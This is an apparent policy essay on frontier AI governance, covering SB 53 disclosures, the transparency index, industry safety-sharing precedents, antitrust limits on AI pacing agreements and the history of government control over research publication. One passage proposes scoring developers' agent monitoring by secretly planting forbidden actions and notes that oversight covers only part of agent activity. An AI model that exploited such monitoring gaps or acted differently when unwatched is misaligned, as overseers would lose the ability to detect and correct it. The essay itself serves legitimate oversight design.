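California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework that describes how they assess and limit catastrophic risks, and a report with each new model. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) lists what the report must contain. It includes basic facts such as the model's release date, supported languages and intended uses. A large developer must also give the results of its risk assessments, say whether outside evaluators took part and explain how it followed its own framework. Developers can put all this in a *system card*, a document describing a new model's tests and limitations, which many already published. They may leave out trade secrets.

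Companies that sign the European Union's code of practice send their safety framework and a report on each covered model to the EU AI Office. They only have to publish summaries, and only where doing so helps to assess or reduce a systemic risk. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds that American state bills, the EU rules and companies' voluntary frameworks broadly agree but differ on key definitions and scope.

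SB 53 changed the legal status of these documents more than their form. Anthropic published a new framework in December 2025 to comply with the law, separate from its existing safety policy. The state can now hold a company to its description of its own safeguards, but it needs to know when the company has departed from them. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) points out that the law has no systematic way to check, so enforcement depends on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. The law's supporters describe its approach as "trust but verify", a phrase from *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), but so far California has mostly had to take companies at their word.

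An early dispute showed how hard it can be to tell whether a company has complied. In February 2026 a watchdog group, the Midas Project, accused OpenAI of breaking the law by releasing a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, without safeguards that OpenAI's own framework required. OpenAI replied that the safeguards applied only to models that could also work autonomously for long periods, and said the wording was ambiguous. A factory that reports its benzene in pounds cannot dispute what it meant in the same way, because the unit has a fixed definition. In November the Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues) still listed the frameworks' level of detail among the choices California had to make.

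### What the transparency index found

Researchers at Stanford, Berkeley, Princeton and MIT have tried to measure how much AI companies disclose. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company reveals its training compute or main data sources.

| Edition | Average score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|
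| October 2023 | 37 | 54 |
| May 2024 | 58 | 85 |
| December 2025 | 40 | 95 |

The fall in 2025 partly reflects a harder test, because the researchers replaced many indicators and added companies such as Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI. But some companies did become more secretive. AI21 Labs disclosed the training compute and energy use of its model in 2024 but not in 2025. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* reports that Meta's score fell from 60 to 31.

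IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI scored in the middle. Wan and colleagues suggest that these five want to avoid a very low rank but gain little from a high one. A published ranking may therefore lead the worst performers to disclose more without changing what the rest disclose. The companies disclosed least about their training data, their compute and how people use their models. None adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the tests whose results it reported, which matters because a model can score well on questions it has already seen.

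The index counts what companies disclose and does not measure how safe they are. A company could earn points by clearly describing poor safeguards. The 2025 edition came out before SB 53 took effect, so it cannot show whether the law has changed anything.

### Looking for a comparable figure

Readers can compare benzene figures from two plants without knowing much about either, because a pound of benzene is the same everywhere. AI developers' ratings are harder to compare because each company defines its own categories and decides which tests to run. OpenAI rates a model's cyber capability as "High" or "Critical", Google DeepMind uses "critical capability levels", and Anthropic has used numbered safety levels.

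Small differences in method can produce opposite conclusions. Suppose two developers give equally capable models the same hacking task, and each model succeeds in 5% of attempts. One developer lets its model try once and will probably report a failure. The other allows 100 attempts, and the chance of at least one success is

1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰ ≈ 99.4%

A reader who compared two honest system cards could wrongly conclude that one model was far more dangerous than the other if the developers had used different tests or allowed different numbers of attempts. Requiring developers to publish more text would not help much unless they also had to use the same test and state how many attempts they allowed.

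AI companies could report some facts on a standard form. The EU already makes providers of general-purpose models publish a summary of their training data on a common template. A government could also require them to disclose training compute, the dates when a model was first used internally and released to the public, and the share of its tests that outsiders ran. These figures would be easy to compare, but they describe a company's activity better than its safety. Incident counts would make companies that search less carefully for incidents look safer.

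One better candidate is the share of planted misbehaviour that a developer catches. Outside evaluators would secretly insert a common set of forbidden actions into the activity of a company's AI agents, such as an attempt to copy a password. They would count how many the company's monitoring detected, and check how much of its agents' activity the monitoring covered. If the monitoring covers 80% of the activity and catches 95% of the planted actions there, the company catches

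0.80 × 0.95 = 76%

of such actions overall. This assumes that agents are no more likely to misbehave where nobody is watching. The evaluators would also need a large enough sample. If the monitoring catches 190 of 200 planted actions, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 91% to 97%, so a ranking that put a company with 95% above one with 94% would mean very little. The evaluators would have to keep the planted actions secret and change them often, because a developer could otherwise train its monitor to recognise them.

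Somebody would also have to act on the figure. Shareholders may not, because a company like Google earns money from so many products that a bad result for one AI system might hardly affect its share price. Business customers and insurers seem more likely to. A bank choosing between two AI agents could ask for the figure before signing a contract, and an insurer could use it to set a premium. Wan and colleagues found that companies selling mainly to businesses were much more open than those selling to consumers, possibly because business customers already ask questions. But the owner of a website that an agent breaks into may not be a customer of the developer and, like a family living beside a refinery, would then have to rely on journalists, the courts or the government.

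## Sharing safety knowledge between competitors

A company that publishes what it has learned about safety also gives that knowledge to its rivals. This helps the public, since a weakness in one company's product often exists in others. But the company paid for the research, and the details may reveal how its product works. As with incident reports, a written warning can become evidence in a lawsuit, and a meeting of competitors can look like collusion.

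A company that cares only about its own interests will give a rival a safety method when

(p₀ − p₁) × H > c

Here p₀ is the chance that the rival has a serious accident without the method, p₁ is the chance with it, H is the harm the accident would do to the company, and c is the cost of sharing. Suppose the method cuts the rival's risk from 2% a year to 1%, and an accident would cost the company $500 million because officials would temporarily close the whole industry. Sharing is then worth $5 million a year. If an accident would mainly send the rival's customers to the company, H is negative, and the company does better by keeping quiet even when sharing is free. The formula leaves out anything the rival might offer in return.

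A government can lower c by protecting companies from antitrust law and lawsuits, or by providing a neutral host that collects reports and removes names. It can raise H by threatening the whole industry with consequences for one company's accident.

### Wartime penicillin

In July 1941 two Oxford scientists, Howard Florey and Norman Heatley, brought penicillin mould to the United States because British companies were too busy with the war to mass-produce the drug. American companies could make very little at first. In March 1942, treating the first American whose life penicillin saved took about half the country's supply.

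The US government's Committee on Medical Research brought Merck, Squibb, Pfizer and Lederle together in October 1941 and again ten days after Pearl Harbor. At the second meeting, an official from an Agriculture Department laboratory in Peoria, Illinois, explained that the penicillin mould grew far better in corn steep liquor, a by-product of making cornstarch. The companies agreed to continue their own research and report to the committee, which could pass on results with their permission. Merck and Squibb began sharing results directly in February 1942, and Pfizer joined them that September.

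The companies had reason to worry about antitrust law, since the Justice Department was suing other manufacturers over cartels. A June 1942 law let the chairman of the War Production Board, after consulting the attorney general, certify that an act was necessary for the war, which exempted it from antitrust law. Penicillin makers later exchanged production reports under government clearance of this kind. The board considered more than 175 companies for the programme, chose 21, gave them priority for scarce building materials and controlled where every dose went.

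| Year | US output (billions of units) |
|---|---|
| 1943 | 21 |
| 1944 | 1,663 |
| 1945 | More than 6,800 |

Penicillin output grew more than 300-fold in two years, but sharing was only one cause. The government paid for some of the plants, bought most of the product and supplied better strains of mould. British and American chemists also exchanged reports on how to make penicillin synthetically, but that programme never produced a practical method. Sharing seems to have helped most where somebody already had a working process. Companies also gave up less by sharing than they would have in peacetime, because the government would buy whatever they could make.

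### The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations

American utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in December 1979, nine months after the Three Mile Island accident. Every company that runs a commercial reactor in the United States belongs to it. The political scientist Joseph Rees studied it in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994). The title refers to how members depend on one another to operate safely.

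Congress had already given the companies a financial stake in one another's safety. Since 1975 the Price-Anderson Act has required the owners of all large reactors to help pay for an accident at any one of them once the plant's own insurance runs out. Their maximum contribution started at $5 million per reactor and is now more than $150 million. The act also caps the industry's total liability, but *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) points out that the cap does not limit the harm an accident could do.

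About every two years, INPO sends a team of roughly 20 people, some of them from other utilities, to each plant for two weeks. They watch operators and maintenance crews, compare what they see with the best practice elsewhere, and rate the plant from 1 (the best) to 5. INPO does not publish the ratings, but it tells the chief executives how the plants compare at their yearly gathering, so the head of a badly run plant has to face the people whose businesses that plant endangers. The industry's mutual insurer also uses the ratings to set premiums.

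This arrangement was tested at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania. INPO had criticised the plant repeatedly through the early 1980s. Its owner, Philadelphia Electric, promised improvements but changed little. In March 1987 the NRC learned that operators had been sleeping in the control room and ordered the plant to shut down. The following January, INPO's president told the company that its recovery plan did not address the failings of its senior managers. Within weeks the company's chairman and its president were leaving. The plant restarted in 1989.

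INPO's evaluators had seen the problems at Peach Bottom years before the shutdown, which suggests that peers can find safety problems. But a company willing to be embarrassed could ignore them for years. Their criticism forced out the managers only after the NRC had closed the plant and could keep it closed. Rees calls the regulator the "gorilla in the closet". The NRC's resident inspectors were also at the plant throughout.

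American reactors ran at about 56% of capacity in 1980 and 88% in 2000, and emergency shutdowns became much rarer. INPO probably contributed, along with stricter federal rules, the closure of some poor performers and electricity markets that rewarded reliable plants. However, INPO's evaluations missed the corroded reactor lid at Davis-Besse.

Unlike companies in most other industries, most utilities in 1979 were regional monopolies, so a utility in Ohio lost no customers by teaching one in Georgia how to train its operators.

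### Pooled data in aviation

Airlines compete for customers but have long avoided competing on safety. In 1997 a White House commission called for an 80% cut in the fatal accident rate within ten years. The FAA, airlines, manufacturers and unions then formed the Commercial Aviation Safety Team. Its working groups study past accidents, list changes that might have prevented each one, and score those changes for effectiveness and cost. Members voluntarily adopt the best ones. The team claims that the risk of dying on an American commercial flight fell by 83% between 1998 and 2008.

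Pooled flight data cannot explain most of that decline, because the main system for sharing it began only in 2007. Airlines contribute recordings from their aircraft and confidential reports from their crews. MITRE, a nonprofit, combines the data and removes names. Each airline can then compare itself with the industry average without seeing any rival's figures. The FAA has agreed not to use the pool to punish anyone. The pool can reveal patterns that would not be visible in one pilot's near-miss report or one airline's data. In one case it showed that aircraft approaching airports around San Francisco Bay kept setting off terrain warnings over the same hills, so the FAA changed the routes.

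Several other things could explain the 83%. The FAA required terrain warning systems on airliners by 2005, newer aircraft were replacing older ones, and accident rates were falling in much of the world. Fatal crashes are also so rare that the choice of years can change the result. If a country averages one a year and they happen independently, about 37% of years (e⁻¹) will have none. A crash near Buffalo killed 50 people in February 2009, just after the period ended. Even so, no American passenger airline had another crash with multiple deaths until January 2025, which would be hard to explain by luck.

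In that crash an airliner and an Army helicopter collided near Washington, killing 67 people. Investigators found 15,214 occasions between October 2021 and December 2024 when an airliner and a helicopter had come within about a nautical mile horizontally and 400 feet vertically of each other near the airport. The records already existed, as they had before Three Mile Island, but nobody with authority had acted on the pattern.

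### Legal protection for sharing

In the late 1990s many computers stored years as two digits, and nobody knew how many would fail when 1999 became 2000. Companies that had tested their equipment often kept the results to themselves, because a customer could sue over a reassurance that turned out to be wrong. Congress responded in October 1998 with the Year 2000 Information and Readiness Disclosure Act, which offered three kinds of protection:

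- Someone suing over an inaccurate statement generally had to show that its maker knew it was false, meant to deceive or was reckless about the truth.
- A company could label a written statement a "Year 2000 Readiness Disclosure", and courts generally could not admit it as proof that the company's products were defective.
- Companies could work together to fix or prevent date failures without breaking antitrust law, provided that they did not fix prices, divide markets or organise a boycott. This exemption ended in July 2001.

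The date change caused few serious failures. That is weak evidence that the act helped, because countries that had prepared much less, such as Italy, also had few. Congress could write a narrow law quickly because everyone agreed on the problem and knew when it would end.

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 gives similar protection to companies that share defences against cyberattacks or indicators of them, such as the address of a malicious server. Companies must first remove personal information that they know is unrelated to the threat. Even with this protection, the number of indicators passing through the government's automated exchange fell by 93% between 2020 and 2022, partly because one large contributor stopped sharing, according to the Homeland Security inspector general. That figure excludes warnings that companies exchange through industry groups.

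The law's future is uncertain. It lapsed during the government shutdown of autumn 2025 and again early in 2026, according to Federal News Network's *CR extends cyber info sharing law through December* (2026). As of 23 November, it was due to expire on 11 December 2026, according to Bureaucracy Times' *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice* (2026). The House has passed a defence bill that would extend it to 2035 and add a definition of AI, but the Senate is at an impasse, according to MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension*. Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026) reports that Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the committee responsible, wants any long renewal to include a provision on speech. Trade associations warned in July that another lapse would endanger Gold Eagle, a new Treasury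 clearinghouse in which companies and agencies find and patch security flaws.

### When peer pressure works

INPO and the aviation team had three advantages: one firm's accident threatened all the others, members knew enough to judge each other's work, and an outside authority could punish a firm that ignored the group. The penicillin case fits this pattern less well because the companies were trying to make a product rather than prevent an accident, but they could judge each other's results, and the War Production Board controlled the materials they needed.

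The American chemical industry shows what can happen without the outside authority. After Bhopal, its main trade association created Responsible Care, a code of safety and environmental practice that members had to adopt. One company's disaster had clearly hurt the rest, and the industry's chemists had the expertise to judge each other's work. But nobody outside the association enforced the code, and at first the association did not check compliance either. In a 2000 study, Andrew King and Michael Lenox used the Toxics Release Inventory to compare members with other chemical companies, and found that members had cut their pollution no faster than the others, and possibly more slowly.

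Critics also accuse industry safety bodies of keeping bad news from the public. People living near Peach Bottom did not know about INPO's warnings while the plant was running. A campaign group, the Critical Mass Energy Project, sued for event reports that INPO had given the NRC in confidence, and in 1992 a federal appeals court ruled that the NRC could withhold them. INPO's defenders reply, probably correctly, that employees would stop being frank if their remarks could be published. Secrecy also does less damage in the nuclear industry because the NRC publishes its own inspection findings and the event reports that plants must file. Where no such public record exists, a confidential industry body may hold the only written record of safety problems.

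### The Frontier Model Forum

Leading AI developers launched the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023. Its director, Meserole (2026), named six members in congressional testimony: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. In March 2025 they agreed to share information on three subjects, which the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* and its *Progress Update* describe:

- vulnerabilities, such as jailbreaks and poisoned training data;
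- threats, such as attempts to gain unauthorised access to a model;
- "capabilities of concern", such as the ability to help make biological weapons, attack computer systems or act autonomously.

Sharing is voluntary. The Forum reports that members have exchanged information on all three subjects, including collections of jailbreaks, and that this has improved their safety and security. Outsiders have trouble checking that claim. According to *The Frontier Model Forum exists in part to solve exactly this problem*, an otherwise favorable online comment, the full agreement is not public and it is unclear how, or whether, the Forum would enforce it. Just Security adds that SpaceXAI and smaller developers are not members.

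The Forum's members have the expertise to judge each other, but their agreement, as the Forum describes it, covers exchanging information and does not mention visits or ratings. Copying INPO's visits would also be hard, because an engineer from Google who spent two weeks inside OpenAI would learn things worth billions of dollars. Independent evaluators can do some of the assessment, but they have less experience of running a frontier company.

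The outside authority is missing too, since no federal regulator can suspend a developer for ignoring the Forum. The government did use export controls against Claude Fable 5, but without a clear standard for others to follow. H may also be small or negative, since customers can easily switch to a rival. Congress could raise H with a rule like the one in the Price-Anderson Act, under which every frontier developer would pay part of the damages when any one developer's model caused a disaster. Each would then have a financial reason to warn the others, but all would also have a reason to hide a disaster, so the rule would need independent investigators.

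Deciding what to share is harder for AI than for reactors. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that developers share information on risks, incidents and safeguards with each other, and give details of training and development only to the government. The paper concedes that these categories overlap, because a better method of controlling a model can also make it more useful to customers. Under the proposal, only developers that contribute information would receive it. This rewards participation, but a company that refuses to take part may be the one that most needs the warnings. A better rule might reserve detailed research for contributors and send urgent warnings to everyone.

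### What antitrust law allows

In "We Must Pace the Frontier", published on 12 September, Dario Amodei proposed that AI companies in democratic countries coordinate their development. For example, they might agree that a model able to exploit software flaws at a certain rate must pass specified alignment tests before its developer trains or deploys it further. They could also limit training compute or the use of AI to improve AI. Amodei acknowledged that some of this coordination would need government mediation or antitrust waivers, according to Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*. Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis endorsed versions of the idea within hours (Miller, 2026, *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*).

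American courts judge most agreements between competitors under the *rule of reason*, weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. They treat a few kinds, such as price fixing and bare agreements to restrict output, as illegal *per se*, so companies cannot defend them by showing good results. A joint slowdown could count as a restriction on output. In 1978 the National Society of Professional Engineers defended its ban on competitive bidding before the Supreme Court, arguing that bidding on price would lead to cheap and unsafe buildings. The court rejected that defence because Congress had already decided in favour of competition.

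In 2014 the Justice Department and the FTC said in a joint statement that sharing technical information about cyber threats was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns if the sharing was properly designed. The table below relies mainly on that statement, Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* and Holland & Knight's analysis. The facts of a particular agreement could change any of the table's answers.

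| What the companies do | Likely position in the United States |
|---|---|
| One company slows down on its own | Allowed |
| They jointly ask Congress for a law that slows everyone | Allowed; the Constitution protects petitioning |
| They exchange jailbreaks, signs of attack, incident reports or defences | Allowed if they leave out commercial plans |
| They carry out joint safety research or testing | Usually allowed; a federal law on joint research gives partial protection |
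| They write common safety standards | Usually allowed, but doubtful if the standards shut out smaller rivals |
| They exchange details of unreleased capabilities, training budgets or release dates | Doubtful |
| They agree to delay models or limit training compute | Probably illegal without an exemption |

The Forum's third subject, capabilities of concern, is close to the doubtful category. A warning that models of a certain size can now design a dangerous virus is useful for safety, but rivals also learn from it what a company's next product can do. Members could reduce the problem by reporting such findings to a neutral host, which would pass on the warning without the company's release plans.

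Officials from both parties have said that safety work needs no antitrust exemption. Stanley Woodward, who runs the Justice Department's Antitrust Division, offered to meet with any frontier company that has a concern. Jonathan Kanter, who held the job under President Biden, said that antitrust law does not prohibit legitimate safety collaboration. FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson said, "Regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging." *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the companies' request a ruse. Most antitrust experts surveyed in November opposed an exemption but thought that guidance from the agencies would help (U.S. Chamber of Commerce, *AI & Antitrust*, 2026).

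Carmakers have given regulators reason to be suspicious of cooperation between competitors. In 1969 the Justice Department accused American manufacturers of using a joint programme on pollution controls to delay those controls, and the companies settled without admitting it. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million because they had agreed with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust beyond what the law required. In both cases, companies that had discussed reducing pollution allegedly agreed to reduce it less. AI developers propose to hold back a dangerous capability instead, but an agreement could easily lead them to also hold back safety features or cheap products.

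Guidance would probably be enough for exchanging information about threats and vulnerabilities, but an agreement to slow down would need something firmer. Guidance does not bind courts, state attorneys general or private plaintiffs, who can claim three times their losses. Official opinions often take months, according to Just Security, and they can be withdrawn. *DOJ Revives Business Review Letters, Then Withdraws One* (Lent and Schwartz, 2026) describes how the Justice Department invited companies to seek its advance view in July and cancelled a letter from 1987 in August.

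### What an exemption would have to say

Congress already has draft antitrust exemptions for cooperation on AI security. Senators Adam Schiff and Jim Banks introduced the Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act (2026) in July. According to PRIA's summary, the bill would exempt information sharing and limited delays or restrictions that address defined AI security risks. Companies would have to notify the Justice Department in writing, and courts could stop conduct that harmed competition or made the risks worse. A related House proposal, the House Rules Committee's *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33*, separates the exchange of risk information from coordinated delay. Senators had secured a narrow exemption in the annual defence bill earlier in the year, according to *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026), but Congress was still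 negotiating that bill at the start of December.

Having separate exemptions for sharing information and for delay makes sense, because delay needs much stricter conditions. An exemption for delay would have to name the capabilities that justify a delay and set a maximum length. It would also have to exclude agreements on prices, customers and wages, as the Year 2000 law excluded price fixing and market division. It should cover state law and private lawsuits, or companies would still face much of the risk that deters them now. It should also expire, so that Congress has to review how companies used it.

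The companies should not decide for themselves that a delay is necessary. In 1942 a government official had to certify that cooperation served the war effort. Section 708 of the Defense Production Act, which does not expire with most of the act, similarly lets the government sponsor a voluntary agreement among companies for national defence. Companies that follow the agreement have a defence against antitrust claims. The attorney general must first find that no arrangement less harmful to competition would achieve the purpose. No one has tested whether slowing AI development would count as national defence.

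An official would also have to check that everyone was slowing down, since each company would gain by continuing in secret while the others waited. Each company could report its compute to a government body, which would check the figure against the company's records and tell the others only whether that company had stayed within the limit. The companies would then not need to show each other their training plans.

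## State control over what researchers publish

Companies can warn each other about a security flaw and then fix it, but some research results stay dangerous for as long as people can read them. A government may want to see such a result before the rest of the world does, and sometimes to stop its publication. These aims are separate, because a secrecy law can forbid a scientist to publish a result without giving officials any way to find out that it exists.

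### Fission research, 1939–1940

The Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard realised in 1933 that a nuclear chain reaction might release enormous amounts of energy. He feared that someone would build a weapon, so he patented his ideas and persuaded the British government to keep the patent secret, according to Weart's *Scientists with a secret*. When news that uranium nuclei could split reached New York in January 1939, Szilard asked Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, to keep further work quiet. Fermi replied, "Nuts!" He doubted that a chain reaction would work and thought it cautious to play the possibility down, while Szilard thought it safer to assume that it would work.

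The answer depended on how many neutrons a uranium nucleus releases when it splits. If it releases n neutrons on average, and a fraction f of them split another nucleus, the reaction grows when

n × f > 1

If each fission releases two neutrons, more than half of them have to split another nucleus for a chain reaction to grow, which is hard to arrange, but if each releases 3.5, 29% is enough. By mid-March 1939 the Columbia group had estimated that each fission releases about two. That week German troops occupied what was left of Czechoslovakia, and Szilard and Edward Teller persuaded Fermi to ask *Physical Review* to delay the group's papers.

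The plan also needed the French, who were doing the same experiments. On 31 March Szilard's friend Victor Weisskopf cabled Frédéric Joliot-Curie's team in Paris, proposing that physicists keep sending papers to journals, so that nobody lost credit for a discovery, but that the journals delay printing them. Laboratories in America, Britain, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts privately. Leading British physicists agreed, and so did Niels Bohr, although he doubted that the plan would work.

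Joliot-Curie refused the proposal in early April. Smyth's *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, the official American account, attributed this to one letter that *Physical Review* had already published. Weart found more reasons. The French believed in open science and expected somebody else to break the pact. They needed credit for their discoveries to raise money for nuclear power, and they doubted that manuscripts circulating in four countries would stay out of Germany. The proposal also seemed to come only from two refugees with little standing, because Fermi had written to Paris without mentioning secrecy.

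On 22 April the French published an estimate of between three and four neutrons per fission. The true figure is about 2.5, but the paper convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was possible. Scientists in Britain and Germany alerted their governments, and official research followed in both countries.

The US government did not want to act as censor. In April 1940 an admiral suggested that the scientists impose whatever censorship they thought necessary, so Szilard went on persuading people one at a time. Fermi and a student, Herbert Anderson, had found that carbon absorbs very few neutrons, which meant that a reactor could use ordinary graphite. Fermi was furious when Szilard asked him to withhold the measurement, but a senior colleague persuaded him. German scientists later measured carbon's absorption incorrectly and turned to heavy water, which they could never get enough of. Weart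 thinks that publishing Fermi's figure might conceivably have changed the course of the war. This case is the strongest evidence that withholding a result ever worked. Still, Germany never committed the industrial resources that a bomb required, so the correct figure might have given it only a reactor.

In late May Louis Turner of Princeton sent Szilard a paper predicting that a reactor could turn common uranium into a new element suitable for fission. The element was plutonium, which the United States used in the Nagasaki bomb. Turner agreed to delay publication. But on 15 June *Physical Review* published a letter from Edwin McMillan and Philip Abelson at Berkeley, who had made element 93, the first step in Turner's process. They had not seen the connection with fission. In July a German physicist, Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker, suggested something close to Turner's idea in a report for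 the German army, so holding back Turner's paper may have gained little time.

McMillan and Abelson's letter brought protests from as far away as Britain and helped Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin, set up a better system. He asked journal editors to send papers on fission to a committee under the National Research Council. Its members circulated the papers by mail, cleared the harmless ones and held back the rest, promising to publish them later with their original dates. Within weeks the committee covered all American fission research, with no government involvement. The discoverers of plutonium submitted two letters in early 1941 that did not appear until April 1946, according to APS News' *How the Discovery Papers on Plutonium Were Finally Published* (2024).

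Breit succeeded where Szilard had failed partly because nearly every important American physics paper went through the same editor. The collapse of France also helped, because physicists who would have refused six months earlier now thought of themselves as nearly at war.

The absence of published research could itself reveal secret work. In 1942 Georgy Flerov, a Soviet physicist serving in the army, noticed that papers on fission had vanished from foreign journals. He concluded that Western scientists were working on a bomb and wrote to Stalin, according to Scientific Russia's *В 1913 году родился русский физик Георгий Флёров*. Flerov had co-discovered that uranium sometimes splits on its own, and the blog JF Ptak Science Books quotes a Soviet colleague as saying that the lack of any American response to this discovery helped convince the Soviets. Flerov's letter was probably not decisive,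 because Soviet spies had been reporting on British bomb research since 1941. Soviet scientists had also learned a lot from foreign journals before the fission papers disappeared. Maslov (1941), in *Letter from V.A. Maslov to the People's Commissar of Defence of USSR*, proposed military work on atomic energy and relied mostly on papers published abroad.

### Information that is secret from birth

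After the war Congress made fission secrecy permanent. The first draft of the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 would have left basic science free and restricted only related technical information. According to Quist's *Security Classification of Information*, lawmakers could not find a workable line between the two. The final act instead covered "all data" on making or using atomic weapons, producing fissionable material, and using that material to generate power.

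This *Restricted Data* is "born classified", meaning that it is secret from the moment someone thinks of it or writes it down. Other information becomes classified only when an authorised official decides to classify it. The rule applies even to a private person who has never had access to a government document.

In early 1946, a group of physicists submitted a book on fission to the publisher McGraw-Hill. In the preface, they argued that any physicist could have learned the book's contents from the Smyth report and recent journals. *A tale of openness and secrecy*, a Physics Today article by the historian Alex Wellerstein, quotes the preface and describes the trouble that followed.

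The government tested its power in court in 1979. Howard Morland, a freelance journalist, had worked out the basic design of a hydrogen bomb for *The Progressive*, a small magazine. The Energy Department learned of the article when an MIT professor who had seen a draft sent it a copy. The National Research Council's *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996) recounts that a federal judge in Wisconsin then blocked publication, even though Morland had relied on public sources. Six months later a newspaper printed a letter containing similar information. The government dropped the case, and the magazine published the article. No higher court decided whether Congress can make a private citizen's own ideas secret.

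The Atomic Energy Act did not require Morland to tell anyone what he was writing. The lack of such a requirement hardly mattered for decades, because the government owned or paid for almost all nuclear weapons research and could read the results. But it depended on somebody passing on a draft to see what outsiders like Morland were writing.

### Screening patent applications

The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 gives officials regular access to private research through patent applications, which must describe an invention well enough for an expert to make it. Staff at the Patent Office compare each application with a list of sensitive subjects and send possible matches to the defence agencies. If an agency finds that disclosure would harm national security, the office orders the inventor to keep the invention secret and delays the patent. The government must renew each peacetime order every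 year. An inventor who violates an order can face a fine, prison and the loss of the patent.

The current list of subjects is classified. *Dubiously Constitutional, Partially Obsolete* (Nestor, 2026) reports that the most recent public list, from 1971, includes chemical weapons but also solar cells and inflatable boats. Inventors can ask for compensation, though a 1980 congressional report called that right "more illusory than real". Nestor doubts that the orders are compatible with the First Amendment, since courts rarely let the government stop speech in advance.

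| Fiscal year | Orders in force at year end | New orders | New orders on private inventors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 5,915 | 45 | 21 |
| 2021 | 5,976 | 61 | 29 |
| 2022 | 6,057 | 87 | 1 |
| 2023 | 6,155 | 125 | 25 |
| 2024 | 6,471 | 356 | 0 |

Aftergood compiled the figures in *Invention Secrecy Activity* from Patent Office reports. IPWatchdog's *Patent Examiners’ Union Moves to Enjoin Trump from Barring Membership* (2025) reports about 50 new secrecy orders a year out of 600,000 applications, which fits 2020 but is far too low for 2024.

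Over the five years, only 76 of the 674 new orders (about 11%) went to private inventors. Most of the rest covered work by government employees or contractors, which the agencies probably knew about already. Officials may still learn something from the screening when they decide against an order, because the agencies can read the applications that the Patent Office refers to them.

Patent screening can also come too late, because American law lets inventors publish up to a year before they apply for a patent. In the 1980s three Israeli computer scientists presented at conferences a new way to prove one's identity without revealing a password. When they then applied for an American patent, they received a secrecy order. Susan Landau's *Zero Knowledge* reports that the government lifted the order, apparently after the NSA intervened on the scientists' behalf. Screening also misses methods that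 companies keep as trade secrets, because the companies never file an application.

### The cryptography agreement

Until the 1970s, the NSA had little competition in American code-making. Then university researchers invented *public-key cryptography*, which lets two people communicate secretly without first agreeing on a shared key. In 1977 an NSA employee, apparently on his own initiative, warned an engineering society by letter that presenting such work at a conference could break arms export law. The society went ahead with the conference. The following year, the Patent Office put secrecy orders on an encryption device by George Davida of the University of Wisconsin and on a voice scrambler by three engineers in Seattle. Both orders caused an outcry, and the government lifted them within the year.

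The two sides then negotiated. A study group that included mathematicians, university administrators and the NSA's general counsel considered compulsory review and rejected it, partly because the members could not judge how much secrecy was needed. *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications* (Wallerstein, 1982) describes the voluntary system that the group recommended in 1981. Authors would send the NSA a paper when they submitted it to a journal. The NSA would reply promptly and explain, as far as it could, any changes it wanted. An author who disagreed could appeal to a panel with two members appointed by the NSA's director and three by the president's science adviser, and could ignore the result. Davida, the only member of the study group to dissent, feared that a voluntary system would become compulsory.

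By 1982 the NSA had handled about 46 papers. It raised concerns about two, and settled both with the authors. In 1996 the National Research Council found that the system was still running, that the NSA had asked for few changes and that research did not seem to have suffered.

The arrangement worked well as a way to inform the government. The NSA saw new results before most readers did, with almost no burden on the researchers. MIT was already sending it every cryptography paper. But the field had only a few dozen researchers, most of whom knew each other, and produced fewer than 100 papers a year, and the NSA understood the subject at least as well as the authors did. Wallerstein warned that few other fields had these advantages.

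The agreement did not stop strong encryption from spreading. British government mathematicians had secretly discovered the main ideas of public-key cryptography by 1974, and American researchers found them independently within three years. In 1991 the programmer Phil Zimmermann released PGP, a free program that gave ordinary users strong encryption, and copies soon spread abroad. The US government kept export limits on encryption through most of the 1990s and lifted most of them in 2000.

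A simple calculation shows why the number of researchers matters. If each of m groups independently keeps a result quiet for a year with probability q, the chance that all of them do so is

qᵐ

If each group independently has a 95% chance of withholding its results, the chance that all of them do is 77% with five groups and only 8% with fifty. A single group that prefers to publish, as Joliot-Curie's did, reduces that chance to zero.

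Rules on information are often necessary, Vermeer argues, but not enough on their own.

### Recombinant DNA

In the 1970s, biologists tried to act before anyone did a dangerous experiment. They had learned to combine DNA from different organisms, and some worried that they might create a bacterium that carried cancer genes or resisted antibiotics. In 1974 a group led by Paul Berg of Stanford called for a voluntary halt to certain experiments. In February 1975 about 140 people, mostly scientists, met at Asilomar in California and agreed on safety precautions that would let most of the work resume.

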